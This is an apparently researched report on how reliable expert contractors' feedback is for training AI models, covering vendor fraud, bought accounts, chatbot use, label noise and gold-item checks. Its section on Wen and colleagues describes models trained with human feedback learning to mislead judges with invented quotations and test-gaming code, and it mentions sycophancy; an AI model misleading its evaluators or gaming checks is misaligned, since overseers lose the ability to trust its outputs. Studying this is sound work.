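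The students judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification, so the students must have misjudged at least 24% of the planted errors even if all their other mistakes were on true claims. It would be hard to find people with better credentials for the job. The students' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents challenged the existing labels and the students decided who had the better evidence. Changing the task raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, about the same as the gap between trainees and radiologists, without changing anyone's qualifications.

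Rank seems to matter even less in preference comparisons between competent drafts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then had 51 lawyers compare them. Eleven of the lawyers worked at large US firms and 40 came through the vendor Snorkel AI, with experience ranging from 3 to 35 years. Overall, they preferred the draft with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

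In a separate check, the language model GPT-5.4 chose the better of two drafts from adjacent levels 67% to 69% of the time, so legal training gave the lawyers no obvious advantage over it. The better drafts were also longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' margin over chance. The lawyers may have rewarded length for its own sake, or the longer drafts may have covered more.

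The lawyers did better when they compared drafts than when they scored them against rubrics, where the equivalent figure was 54.2%. This held at different levels of experience, though the advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which novices and experienced raters were about equally reliable when they compared work. These findings don't directly measure whether a partner judges better than an associate, but they suggest that a laboratory could gain more by changing how it asks the question than by paying for a more senior lawyer. Yang and colleagues value lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for the large firms and $125 for Snorkel, so a laboratory that chose the firms would need a large improvement to justify the price.

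Credentials are also weak evidence that someone will write a complete answer. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians from China's top grade of hospital wrote replies to 285 of its cases, and other physicians graded them. On average, the replies met 10.2 of the 30 criteria that physicians had written for each case. Doctors are used to leaving out what a colleague or patient already knows, and some of the criteria concern disclaimers and communication. Still, a model trained to imitate those replies would learn to leave out most of what other physicians had asked for.

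Almost any practising physician should know enough for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, and a professor of haematology would probably add little. A specialist could be worth several times the price of a general practitioner when the question is about a rare drug in a patient with liver failure, just as the chemists were worth more inside their own area. The difference between specialists would matter more on an unusual scan than on two polite, medically sound replies that differ in tone. Two specialists with impeccable credentials could choose opposite replies, and the laboratory would have to decide what it wanted before it could say who was right.

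## Reports of cheating, bought accounts and careless work

The researchers in the radiology comparison knew who was reading the scans, but a laboratory that buys feedback through a vendor usually doesn't know who is providing it. The person behind the account may lack the degree on file or may have pasted the task into a chatbot. Even a real specialist may have received a task outside their expertise and too little time to do it. Most of what outsiders know about these problems comes from journalists who obtained internal documents or spoke to anonymous contractors.

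### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

Scale AI was supposed to staff "Bulba Experts", a programme that trained Google's AI systems, with authorities in the relevant fields. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme and spoke to people who had worked on it. The documents describe contractors flooding the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

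Scale's definition of spam covered several different problems: gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Any reader can spot gibberish, incorrect information can be an honest mistake, and ChatGPT's reasoning is sometimes right. A count of spam would therefore not have measured how many people cheated or how many answers were wrong.

Some clients required contractors to have certain degrees, but a former manager at Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees. The manager, who reviewed and approved contractors' work, said the team that allocated workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and they spammed every task. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back using a VPN.

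Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contractors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That would have shut out honest specialists there while doing little to stop anyone who could disguise their location. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The claim about safeguards could be true even if much of what the documents describe is accurate, because the documents cover what contractors submitted, not what Google received. A random sample of the delivered data would show how well the safeguards worked, but neither company has published one. The former manager's account makes it hard to believe that they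 caught everything, though it covers only one part of the operation. Scale's platform Outlier now checks candidates' careers against outside records, so the lack of degree checks may no longer be typical of the company.

Scale also banned some workers by mistake. Business Insider reviewed 85 of its project documents, some of which listed workers as "mistakenly banned", while others labelled workers as "cheating". Anyone with the link could open the documents and, in some cases, edit them. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, which would have been useful to anyone pretending to be a trained contractor.

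### The market in Outlier accounts

Someone who can't pass a vendor's screening can try to use the account of a person who has. In *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, reporters for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, report finding Facebook groups where people offered accounts at Outlier and similar companies. Pay depends on the country where an account is registered, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn far more through a Canadian or Spanish account.

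The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man calling himself Felix, with a Kenyan phone number, wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Because Outlier looks for VPNs, he connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. After the confirmation text arrived on Bartolome's phone, Outlier asked for a photo of his ID, and the reporters stopped there.

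They therefore never found out whether Outlier would have approved the account. But the photo would have shown a real person's genuine document. That person had agreed to take part, and could have passed every step and then handed over the password. Felix claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but the reporters could not confirm this.

Bartolome also tried to buy a finished account. A seller called Rehan asked for $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", then $50 more. The reporters paid the first $100 but never received an account. Some of the advertised accounts evidently do not exist, so counting advertisements would overstate the size of the trade.

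The reporters then posed as "Tudor" and advertised for someone to do Outlier tasks in return for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans were interested. One of them, Victor, said he worked on maths, chemistry and biology and that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another, Jonathan, sent images of his work on an Italian account, including the address of the proxy he had used. A third, Mugo, said he managed a team of workers but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

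These people were looking for work and had a reason to exaggerate. Still, Jonathan's images are fairly good evidence that some borrowed accounts reach paid tasks. Mugo's story, if true, is evidence that one person could control dozens of accounts and that Outlier was catching them. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

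AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

Someone using a borrowed account may still do good work. Victor said he kept his access by submitting good work, and a Kenyan chemist could easily be better at chemistry than the Canadian who owns the account. In that case the degree on file belongs to the wrong person, but the account's past scores are still a fair guide to the next task until the owner passes the account to somebody else. The laboratory could not detect that change from the account name.

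### AI use on OpenAI's projects

Some contractors let a chatbot do the work even though vendors forbid it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors on OpenAI projects described the practice, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

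Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has used AI for a task. It did not say how many experts it had removed.

Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. One internal document forbids them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. They also may not use the writing assistant Grammarly for their own comments. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help contractors hide AI use.

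The secrecy makes sense, but it prevents an honest contractor from answering the accusation. A lawyer who has always written polished, repetitive prose with plenty of dashes could look guilty. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example in a chat channel and ask whether it is AI-generated, the answer is usually yes. Nobody in the channel can check that opinion.

The rules are also easy to evade. In Dzieza's feature in 凤凰网, a retail expert describes writing requests that a model would fail. As the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they could not answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the new version sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewrite the request to sound more human.

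She did know retail, and Mercor had no obvious reason to reject her at screening. A stricter degree check would have kept out some of the people who entered "Bulba Experts" without the required degrees, but it would not have affected her.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes tried to sabotage them by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This single anonymous account is little evidence of how common sabotage is, but even a small amount would noticeably raise the error rate. If honest contractors chose the worse answer 8% of the time, and 1% of all comparisons came from people who always did so, the overall error rate would be 8.9%. If that 1% were random choices instead, it would be 8.4%. Picking the worst answer every time takes knowledge, so a qualified physician could do more damage this way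 than someone who was guessing.

### Work outside a contractor's field

Some feedback is unreliable even though the contractor is honest. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for people at GlobalLogic who rated answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Previously, raters had to skip any prompt for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the new rule, under which raters should not skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the knowledge they lacked.

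Raters could still skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. One contractor objected in an internal message that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone with more expertise. Some raters with no medical background had to assess highly technical answers about rare diseases.

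Google replied that raters judge content and also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help to measure how well its systems work. This is a reasonable defence for some tasks. A historian can tell whether an explanation of heart failure is readable, and Google can use the note to set aside that person's view of the medicine. But the defence holds only if Google keeps the note attached to the rating and uses it. If someone later averaged all the scores without checking the notes, the historian's score would count as much as a cardiologist's.

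The practice dates back to at least 2023, when Bloomberg reported that contractors rating Google's chatbot had to assess answers on subjects such as drug doses and state law without specific expertise. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes Bloomberg's finding that some deadlines were as short as three minutes. OnLabor adds that some of these raters earned as little as $14 an hour and said they had no time to check the facts. Three minutes might be enough for a rater who already knew the answer to the warfarin question, but not for one who had to look up both drugs and then read two replies.

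Recruiting more specialists does not help if the vendor gives the work to other people. The sociologist Antonio Casilli accuses Scale of this in a polemical post on casilli.fr, *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*. He cites a year-long investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. If that is right, a count of the PhDs on a platform may include many who have never worked on a client's data.

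### Time limits and sudden changes

AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 data workers and interviewed over 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Their second article, *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reports that Outlier contractors who ran out of time on a task could abandon it or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, contractors who also used up the extra time were paid nothing.

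A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document that the system had flagged for two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other in time, and faced going unpaid for the task. As the time limit approaches, a careful expert has a strong reason to make any change that might clear the flag, whether or not it improves the document.

At Mercor, nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding over time while deadlines got shorter and pay fell. Katya, the former journalist, had her first project paused after two days and then cancelled. She later accepted an offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later, and worked until she had to sleep. A subsequent project was almost identical to the first, except that she also had to write questions the model could not answer correctly, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

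Short deadlines can also distort the data that managers use to set the next deadline. Chris, a television writer on another Mercor project, switched off the timer while he read instructions and kept working unpaid after he passed the limit, so his recorded times were shorter than his actual ones. If enough people do this, a manager who relies on recorded times could conclude that the limit is generous and cut it again, putting more pressure on everyone else to skim or use a chatbot.

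Vendors have reasons to set time limits. They pay by the hour, clients change their minds, and without limits some people would bill for time they had not worked. But a limit that is reasonable for an average task will be too short for the hardest ones, where an expert's knowledge should be most valuable.

### How common AI use is

The reports are good evidence that cheating and careless work happen in programmes that vendors describe as expert. They can't show how often, because nobody has published the total number of contractors or tasks. Removing 50 people for using AI would affect 25% of a project with 200 members but less than 0.2% of Mercor's 30,000 contractors. Even the size of Google's workforce is uncertain. The Nation (2025) gives one estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten companies. The number of removals also depends on how hard a vendor looks, so the strictest vendor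 could have the worst-looking record.

Researchers have measured AI use among ordinary online workers, who answer surveys and do small tasks. In an early estimate from 2023, 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when summarising text. This task was unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, since chatbots summarise well.

More recent rates differ greatly between platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They recorded what participants copied and pasted. They classed participants as suspected AI users if they copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI.

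By this measure, 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants used AI, compared with 8% on Prolific. The Prolific figure represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. Participants on both platforms needed an approval rate above 98% on earlier work, a simple tier based on past scores. The same threshold therefore admitted two groups with very different rates of AI use.

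Speed may also be a poor warning sign. In the study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of responses were now useless for other reasons, such as answering "yes" to an open question.

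The most direct measurement of AI-assisted submissions comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model classified whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially helped with each answer. Its classifications agreed reasonably well with human judgements on a sample of 100 submissions (kappa = 0.76).

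| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a submission | 68.4% |
| Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |
| Share of those submissions from the top 5% of workers | 64.1% |
| Approval rate with help from ChatGPT | 99.6% |
| Approval rate without it | 99.7% |

The first two rows show how a contractor can see people using AI "all the time" even if most work is genuine. Two-thirds of these workers had used AI at least once, but it affected only one submission in a hundred. The rate did not rise detectably over more than three years, even though chatbots improved greatly.

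The 1% may be too low, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues could not observe. It may also be too high, because it includes cases where AI was allowed and because regular ChatGPT users are probably more likely than others to use it at work. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers who were not selected for AI use, 11% said when asked directly that they had used AI on a study at least once.

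Researchers who hire online workers often don't notice AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. Most of the 44 had recognized them by an AI-like writing style. Style doesn't help with preference comparisons and scores, where the contractor may write nothing. In the Prolific data, about half of the submissions with AI help included a choice, rating or exact answer that came from ChatGPT.

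None of these studies covers physicians or lawyers who work for AI laboratories. Their rate could be lower, since they have more to lose and their employers often monitor their screens. But it could also be higher, since Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely on longer and better-paid studies, and expert tasks are much longer and better paid than a typical survey. A rate between 1% and 10% of tasks seems more plausible than the 84% of Mechanical Turk participants, though that is a guess.

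### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows why a ban can fail even when the penalty looks severe. Suppose a chatbot saves a contractor time worth $60 on a task. The vendor audits 10% of tasks, an audit catches half of the cheats, and removal from the platform costs the contractor $1,000 in future earnings. The expected loss is

0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000 = $50

The contractor therefore gains an average of $10 per task by cheating. The vendor could reverse this by auditing more than 12% of tasks, by catching more than 60% of the cheats it audits, or by making removal cost the contractor more than $1,200.

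The cost of removal varies most from person to person. If removal cost a physician who earns $20,000 a year through the platform under a verified name a year of that income, the expected loss would be about $1,000 for each task they cheated on. This is an argument for high tiers apart from knowledge, because good pay and a checked identity give people something to lose. For someone who could return with another account for $100, the expected loss would be only $5. For an honest expert who expects the project to end on Friday, as Katya's did, removal might cost no more than a few days' pay.

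False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If an audit wrongly flags 20% of honest work, an honest contractor faces an expected loss of $20 per task (0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000). Cheating then raises that loss by only $30 and still saves $60. A vendor that told its reviewers to be more suspicious could catch more cheats but weaken the incentive to be honest.

Most people are more honest than this arithmetic predicts. On Prolific, using ChatGPT barely changed the chance of being paid. Researchers approved all 60 submissions that used it despite a clear ban on AI and for which they had made a payment decision. If people cared only about money, AI use should have been widespread, but 99% of submissions showed no sign of it. The time saved on a short survey may not be worth the trouble, and many people presumably want to do the job properly.

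The few heavy users would also be fairly easy to find. The top 21 workers in the Prolific data had about 217 AI-assisted submissions each, and the others who had ever used ChatGPT had about ten each. With a 5% chance of being caught each time, as in the example, nearly all of the 21 would be caught before they finished, but about 60% of those with ten submissions would escape. Without the top 21, the share of AI-assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%.

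## What flawed feedback does to the trained model

A laboratory may not need to catch every contractor who cheats or skims. A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so a few wrong ones hardly change what it learns. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out, and a laboratory with enough data could train a good model on the work of mediocre raters without a credential tier that guarantees their reliability.

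Anthropic took roughly this approach in 2022. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a similar return to a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

### Why random errors average out

Say that informed judges would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, so the true preference rate p is 0.80. Now flip a share e of the labels at random. A label favours A if it did so originally and escaped the flip, or if it favoured B and got flipped:

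observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

With e = 0.2, the 0.80 becomes 0.68. The preference for A looks weaker, but A still wins, as it would for any e below one half.

Flips reduce the distance from 50% to 1 − 2e times its original size, here from 30 points to 18. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, the laboratory needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons for the same confidence.

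| Share of labels flipped | 0.80 becomes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.68 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.62 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.56 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.53 | 100 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proved a bound of the same form for a trained model. The upper limit on how far the model falls short of the best possible one is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. The proof covers a simplified type of model and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it during training.

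A laboratory can weigh this extra data against the price of a better tier. If a top tier errs on 8% of comparisons and a general crowd on 15%, the crowd has to supply about 1.44 times as many comparisons for the same result. The crowd is then cheaper if the top tier charges more than 1.44 times as much per comparison. HealthBench's physicians, with an estimated error rate of about 13%, would need only 1.8 times as much data as perfect graders, provided their errors were random.

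### Experiments with randomly wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested the effect of flawed feedback on summaries and chatbot replies. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the resulting preferences, and trained a small model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on them. They counted how often its answers beat those it had given before this training.

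Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points, which fits the steep rise in the table. Training still helped at 45% noise but became harmful at 50%, where the labels carried no information. When the researchers made errors more likely for answers close in quality, the damage was about the same as from random flips at the same overall noise rate.

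Reward models seem similarly tolerant. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on a standard test after training on clean labels and 80.4% after training with a quarter of the labels randomised. Some of the randomised labels would have been right by chance, so the true error rate was below 25%. Shifting the whole rating scale up or down did less harm, with scores between 80.8% and 84.6%. This suggests that level noise, such as one physician grading more harshly than another, may do little damage.

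The danger grows when a laboratory trains a chatbot against the reward model for a long time. A reward model trained on noisy data overrates some answers, and training steers the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers, including the overrated ones. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) tested this in a simulation where another model stood in for the human expert. The quality of the chatbot's answers kept rising when the reward model was trained on clean comparisons, but fell late in training when the comparisons were noisy. The win rates were 74.3% with clean comparisons and 48.7% with noisy ones.

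Stopping earlier or collecting more comparisons might have prevented much of that loss. Neither helps if the comparisons themselves point the wrong way.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose the longer of two answers is usually worse, and careful judges would pick it 40% of the time, but contractors pick it 60% of the time because it looks thorough. The observed rate typically lands within about five points of 60% with 100 comparisons, and within about half a point with 10,000. The contractors' shared preference for length causes a 20-point error in both cases, and the larger dataset only gives the reward model stronger misleading evidence that longer answers are better.

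Random flips can't cause such a reversal while e is below one half, but shared errors can, because they concentrate in particular kinds of questions, where they can exceed 50% even when the overall error rate is low. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of 321,600 comparisons in a common human dataset are noisy, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of those disagreements may be legitimate differences in taste, but the formula's assumption that errors fall evenly across the data evidently does not hold.

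Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. The paper also mentions the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

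Professional training does not necessarily remove these tastes. The lawyers in JudgmentBench, for example, seem to have favoured longer drafts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests comparing answers with length held constant. This helps with a bias the laboratory has already noticed, but it would not reveal that a panel of physicians had all learned the same outdated dose.

### Wrong answers that people approved

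Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Reward models trained on human judgements scored the story answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing two very simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

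The researchers then asked 35 people from the freelance site Upwork to judge the story answers within three minutes each, and ten students to judge the programs within ten minutes. The table gives the share of wrong answers they approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
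| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. With the general reward, approval of all answers rose by 9.4 points, while true correctness fell by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The story model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed others. The judges probably weren't careless, since they earned more for correct decisions and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. In each setting, the error rate rose for at least 71% of the judges, so the increase wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

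Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary training on human feedback. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the reward models never saw the stories, while the model in training saw only the opening of each one. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training can teach a model little except how to sound right when the model can't find the right answer and earns no extra reward for giving it.

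When the researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three settings, did not repeat the human study, and changed several things at once. When they used the newer model with the stories cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*. They argue that real raters often lack the time to check a long document, and say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate this.

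The criticism does not change the finding that people in the study approved more wrong answers. But the study is better evidence about feedback from judges who can't check the facts than about human feedback in general. Expert contractors can be in the same position. A cardiologist with three minutes and no access to the cited trial has to judge largely by how plausible an answer sounds, and a higher credential tier doesn't provide more time or access to the trial. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they say the known cases in real products came from optimising for users' reactions, which differ from paid raters' judgements.

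### Wrong answer keys

Random errors are less likely to cancel out when a laboratory trains on questions with answer keys, because one expert's key decides the reward for a question every time. The model typically writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that match the key more likely. If the expert made a common mistake and three of the model's 16 answers contain it, those three earn the reward.

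Researchers disagree about how much flawed feedback harms the trained model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on 2,048 questions each. They replaced some of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, results in most settings stayed close to those from training with no keys replaced. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with as many as 70% wrong keys. With 50% wrong keys, however, Llama models got worse, and so did Qwen models on problems about graphs.

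The Qwen models had been trained on far more mathematics before this stage. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on extra mathematical text and worked solutions, it too could learn from answer keys that were 70% wrong. A safe error rate therefore depends on the model as well as the contractors, and a vendor usually doesn't know which model the work is for.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged an earlier result that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from right ones. In a sample of 20 supposedly wrong keys, eight were correct. After they removed the correct keys from the full set, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters trained on the rest scored 8% to 10% lower on maths tests than the same model trained on clean keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only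 for putting its answer in the required format.

Smaller amounts of noise also did some damage, with a loss of 1.5% at 10% wrong keys. The loss grew steadily from there, and there was no threshold below which errors were harmless. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions seem to, since Rahman and colleagues might well describe a 1.5% loss as close to clean training.

Zhu and Kang's other experiment is more relevant to expert feedback because people made the errors in its data. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions that people had translated into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original version than on the corrected one, and an algorithm designed to compensate for noise did not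 reliably help.

Those losses are as large as those from entirely wrong answer keys in maths, even though more than a third of the BIRD tasks needed no correction. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason not to use random flips to predict the harm from human mistakes. BIRD's error rate is far above the 5% to 25% that seems likely for hard questions written by specialists, so the loss from an ordinary batch of expert work would probably be smaller.

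### Training on experts' rubrics

Good expert criteria can improve a model with little data. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on about 900 tasks, mostly in business writing and planning. Experts had written 10 to 40 criteria for each task. On new tasks, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a model about 60 times as large that had not had this training. The model also improved on two tests by other organisations, from 28.2% to 36.6% on one and from 41.1% to 51.2% on the other.

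The researchers work for the vendor Surge AI, which sells this kind of data, and the results come from a single training run. They also did not vary who wrote the rubrics, so the results don't show whether the same number of tasks with rubrics from less qualified writers would have produced a smaller gain. None of the training studies in this section compared raters from different credential tiers, so the benefit of a higher tier to the trained model remains unmeasured.

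Surge's method for testing criteria may matter as much as the experts' qualifications. The person who wrote a criterion graded an answer by hand and checked that the grading model agreed, then altered the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grading model flagged the phrase "his heart", so the writer had to specify which kind of alliteration counted. Mehta and colleagues warn that training efficiently finds and exploits noise in the grader.

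Some of that noise is easy to remove. *RAR^2* (2026) had a model apply each criterion several times and dropped the criteria on which its verdicts were unreliable. This improved training on HealthBench and two other sets of professional tasks, at two model sizes. But repeated grading only detects inconsistency. If a criterion rewards a dangerous dose and the model applies it the same way every time, this method would keep it.

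Missing criteria cause a similar problem. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that a fixed list of general criteria trained models less well than criteria written for each question, because the fixed list left out what mattered for particular questions. Even with expert criteria for each task, training may improve the easier aspects of a response first. In the run described in *Autorubric*, style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. The average score also fell after the third of five passes through the data.

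### Which errors matter most

Random slips and differences in how strict raters are seem to matter least in large sets of comparisons, as long as error rates stay well below 40%. They matter more in answer keys and rubrics, where one person's mistake recurs throughout training. The worst errors are those that many raters share and a model can exploit, such as approving any confident answer they have no time to check. Even training data that passes safety screening can make a model misaligned, as Anthropic showed in October 2026.

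This is a better reason for laboratories to pay for experts than that they make fewer slips. Laypeople who can't see the flaw in a fluent medical answer will tend to make the same mistake, and hiring thousands of them won't correct it, though one competent physician might. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often already judge better than non-experts, so only the best human judgements can improve them further.

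But a tier with a lower average error rate can be more dangerous. Suppose a crowd errs at random on 15% of comparisons, while a panel of physicians errs on only 5%. The physicians' errors all concern one drug, the subject of one comparison in twenty, because they all learned advice that has since changed. With about twice as much data as a perfect panel would need, the crowd's comparisons would teach the reward model the right preferences, including those about the drug. The physicians' comparisons would teach it to prefer the old advice, and hiring more physicians with the same training would only strengthen that preference.

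## Ways to check the work without trusting the worker

A laboratory would want to find the outdated advice about that one drug before training on the physicians' comparisons. The physicians' degrees won't reveal it, so the laboratory has to check their judgements. Some methods require answers that someone already trusts. Others compare contractors with each other, and most of these work only if the contractors' mistakes are unrelated.

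### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a trusted answer, mixed into ordinary work to test the contractor. Suppose a contractor gets n of them right and none wrong. The highest error rate p that is still plausible is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, the earlier audit example needed about 60 clean items for a 5% limit, and a 1% limit takes about 300. Judging 300 gold items would take one contractor more than seven working weeks if each judgement takes over an hour, as in GDPval, or 25 hours at five minutes each.

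The test also rejects many good contractors. A contractor who errs on 2% of items has only a 30% chance of completing 60 items without a mistake. Allowing one mistake makes the test fairer, but the laboratory then needs 93 items for the same 5% limit. Some weak contractors will still pass by luck. If 1,000 people who each err 5% of the time take the 60-item test, about 46 will make no mistakes.

A cheaper option is to spread 60 gold items across a whole tier. The results give an upper bound on the tier's average error rate, but the average could hide a few very poor contractors or one subject that everyone gets wrong.

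Gold items also have to resemble the paid work, and contractors must not recognise them. But contractors who share a chat channel can warn each other about a familiar question, and trusted answers are much easier to write for settled questions than for difficult ones. If the gold items covered only textbook drug interactions, the physicians with the outdated advice could get a perfect score.

Mistakes in the answer key can penalize contractors who are right and pass those who make the same mistakes as the key's author. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a flawless contractor has less than a 5% chance of a clean record on 60 items. Perhaps 5% to 25% of expert-written items have a fault when the questions are hard, so the gold set for those questions needs several rounds of checking.

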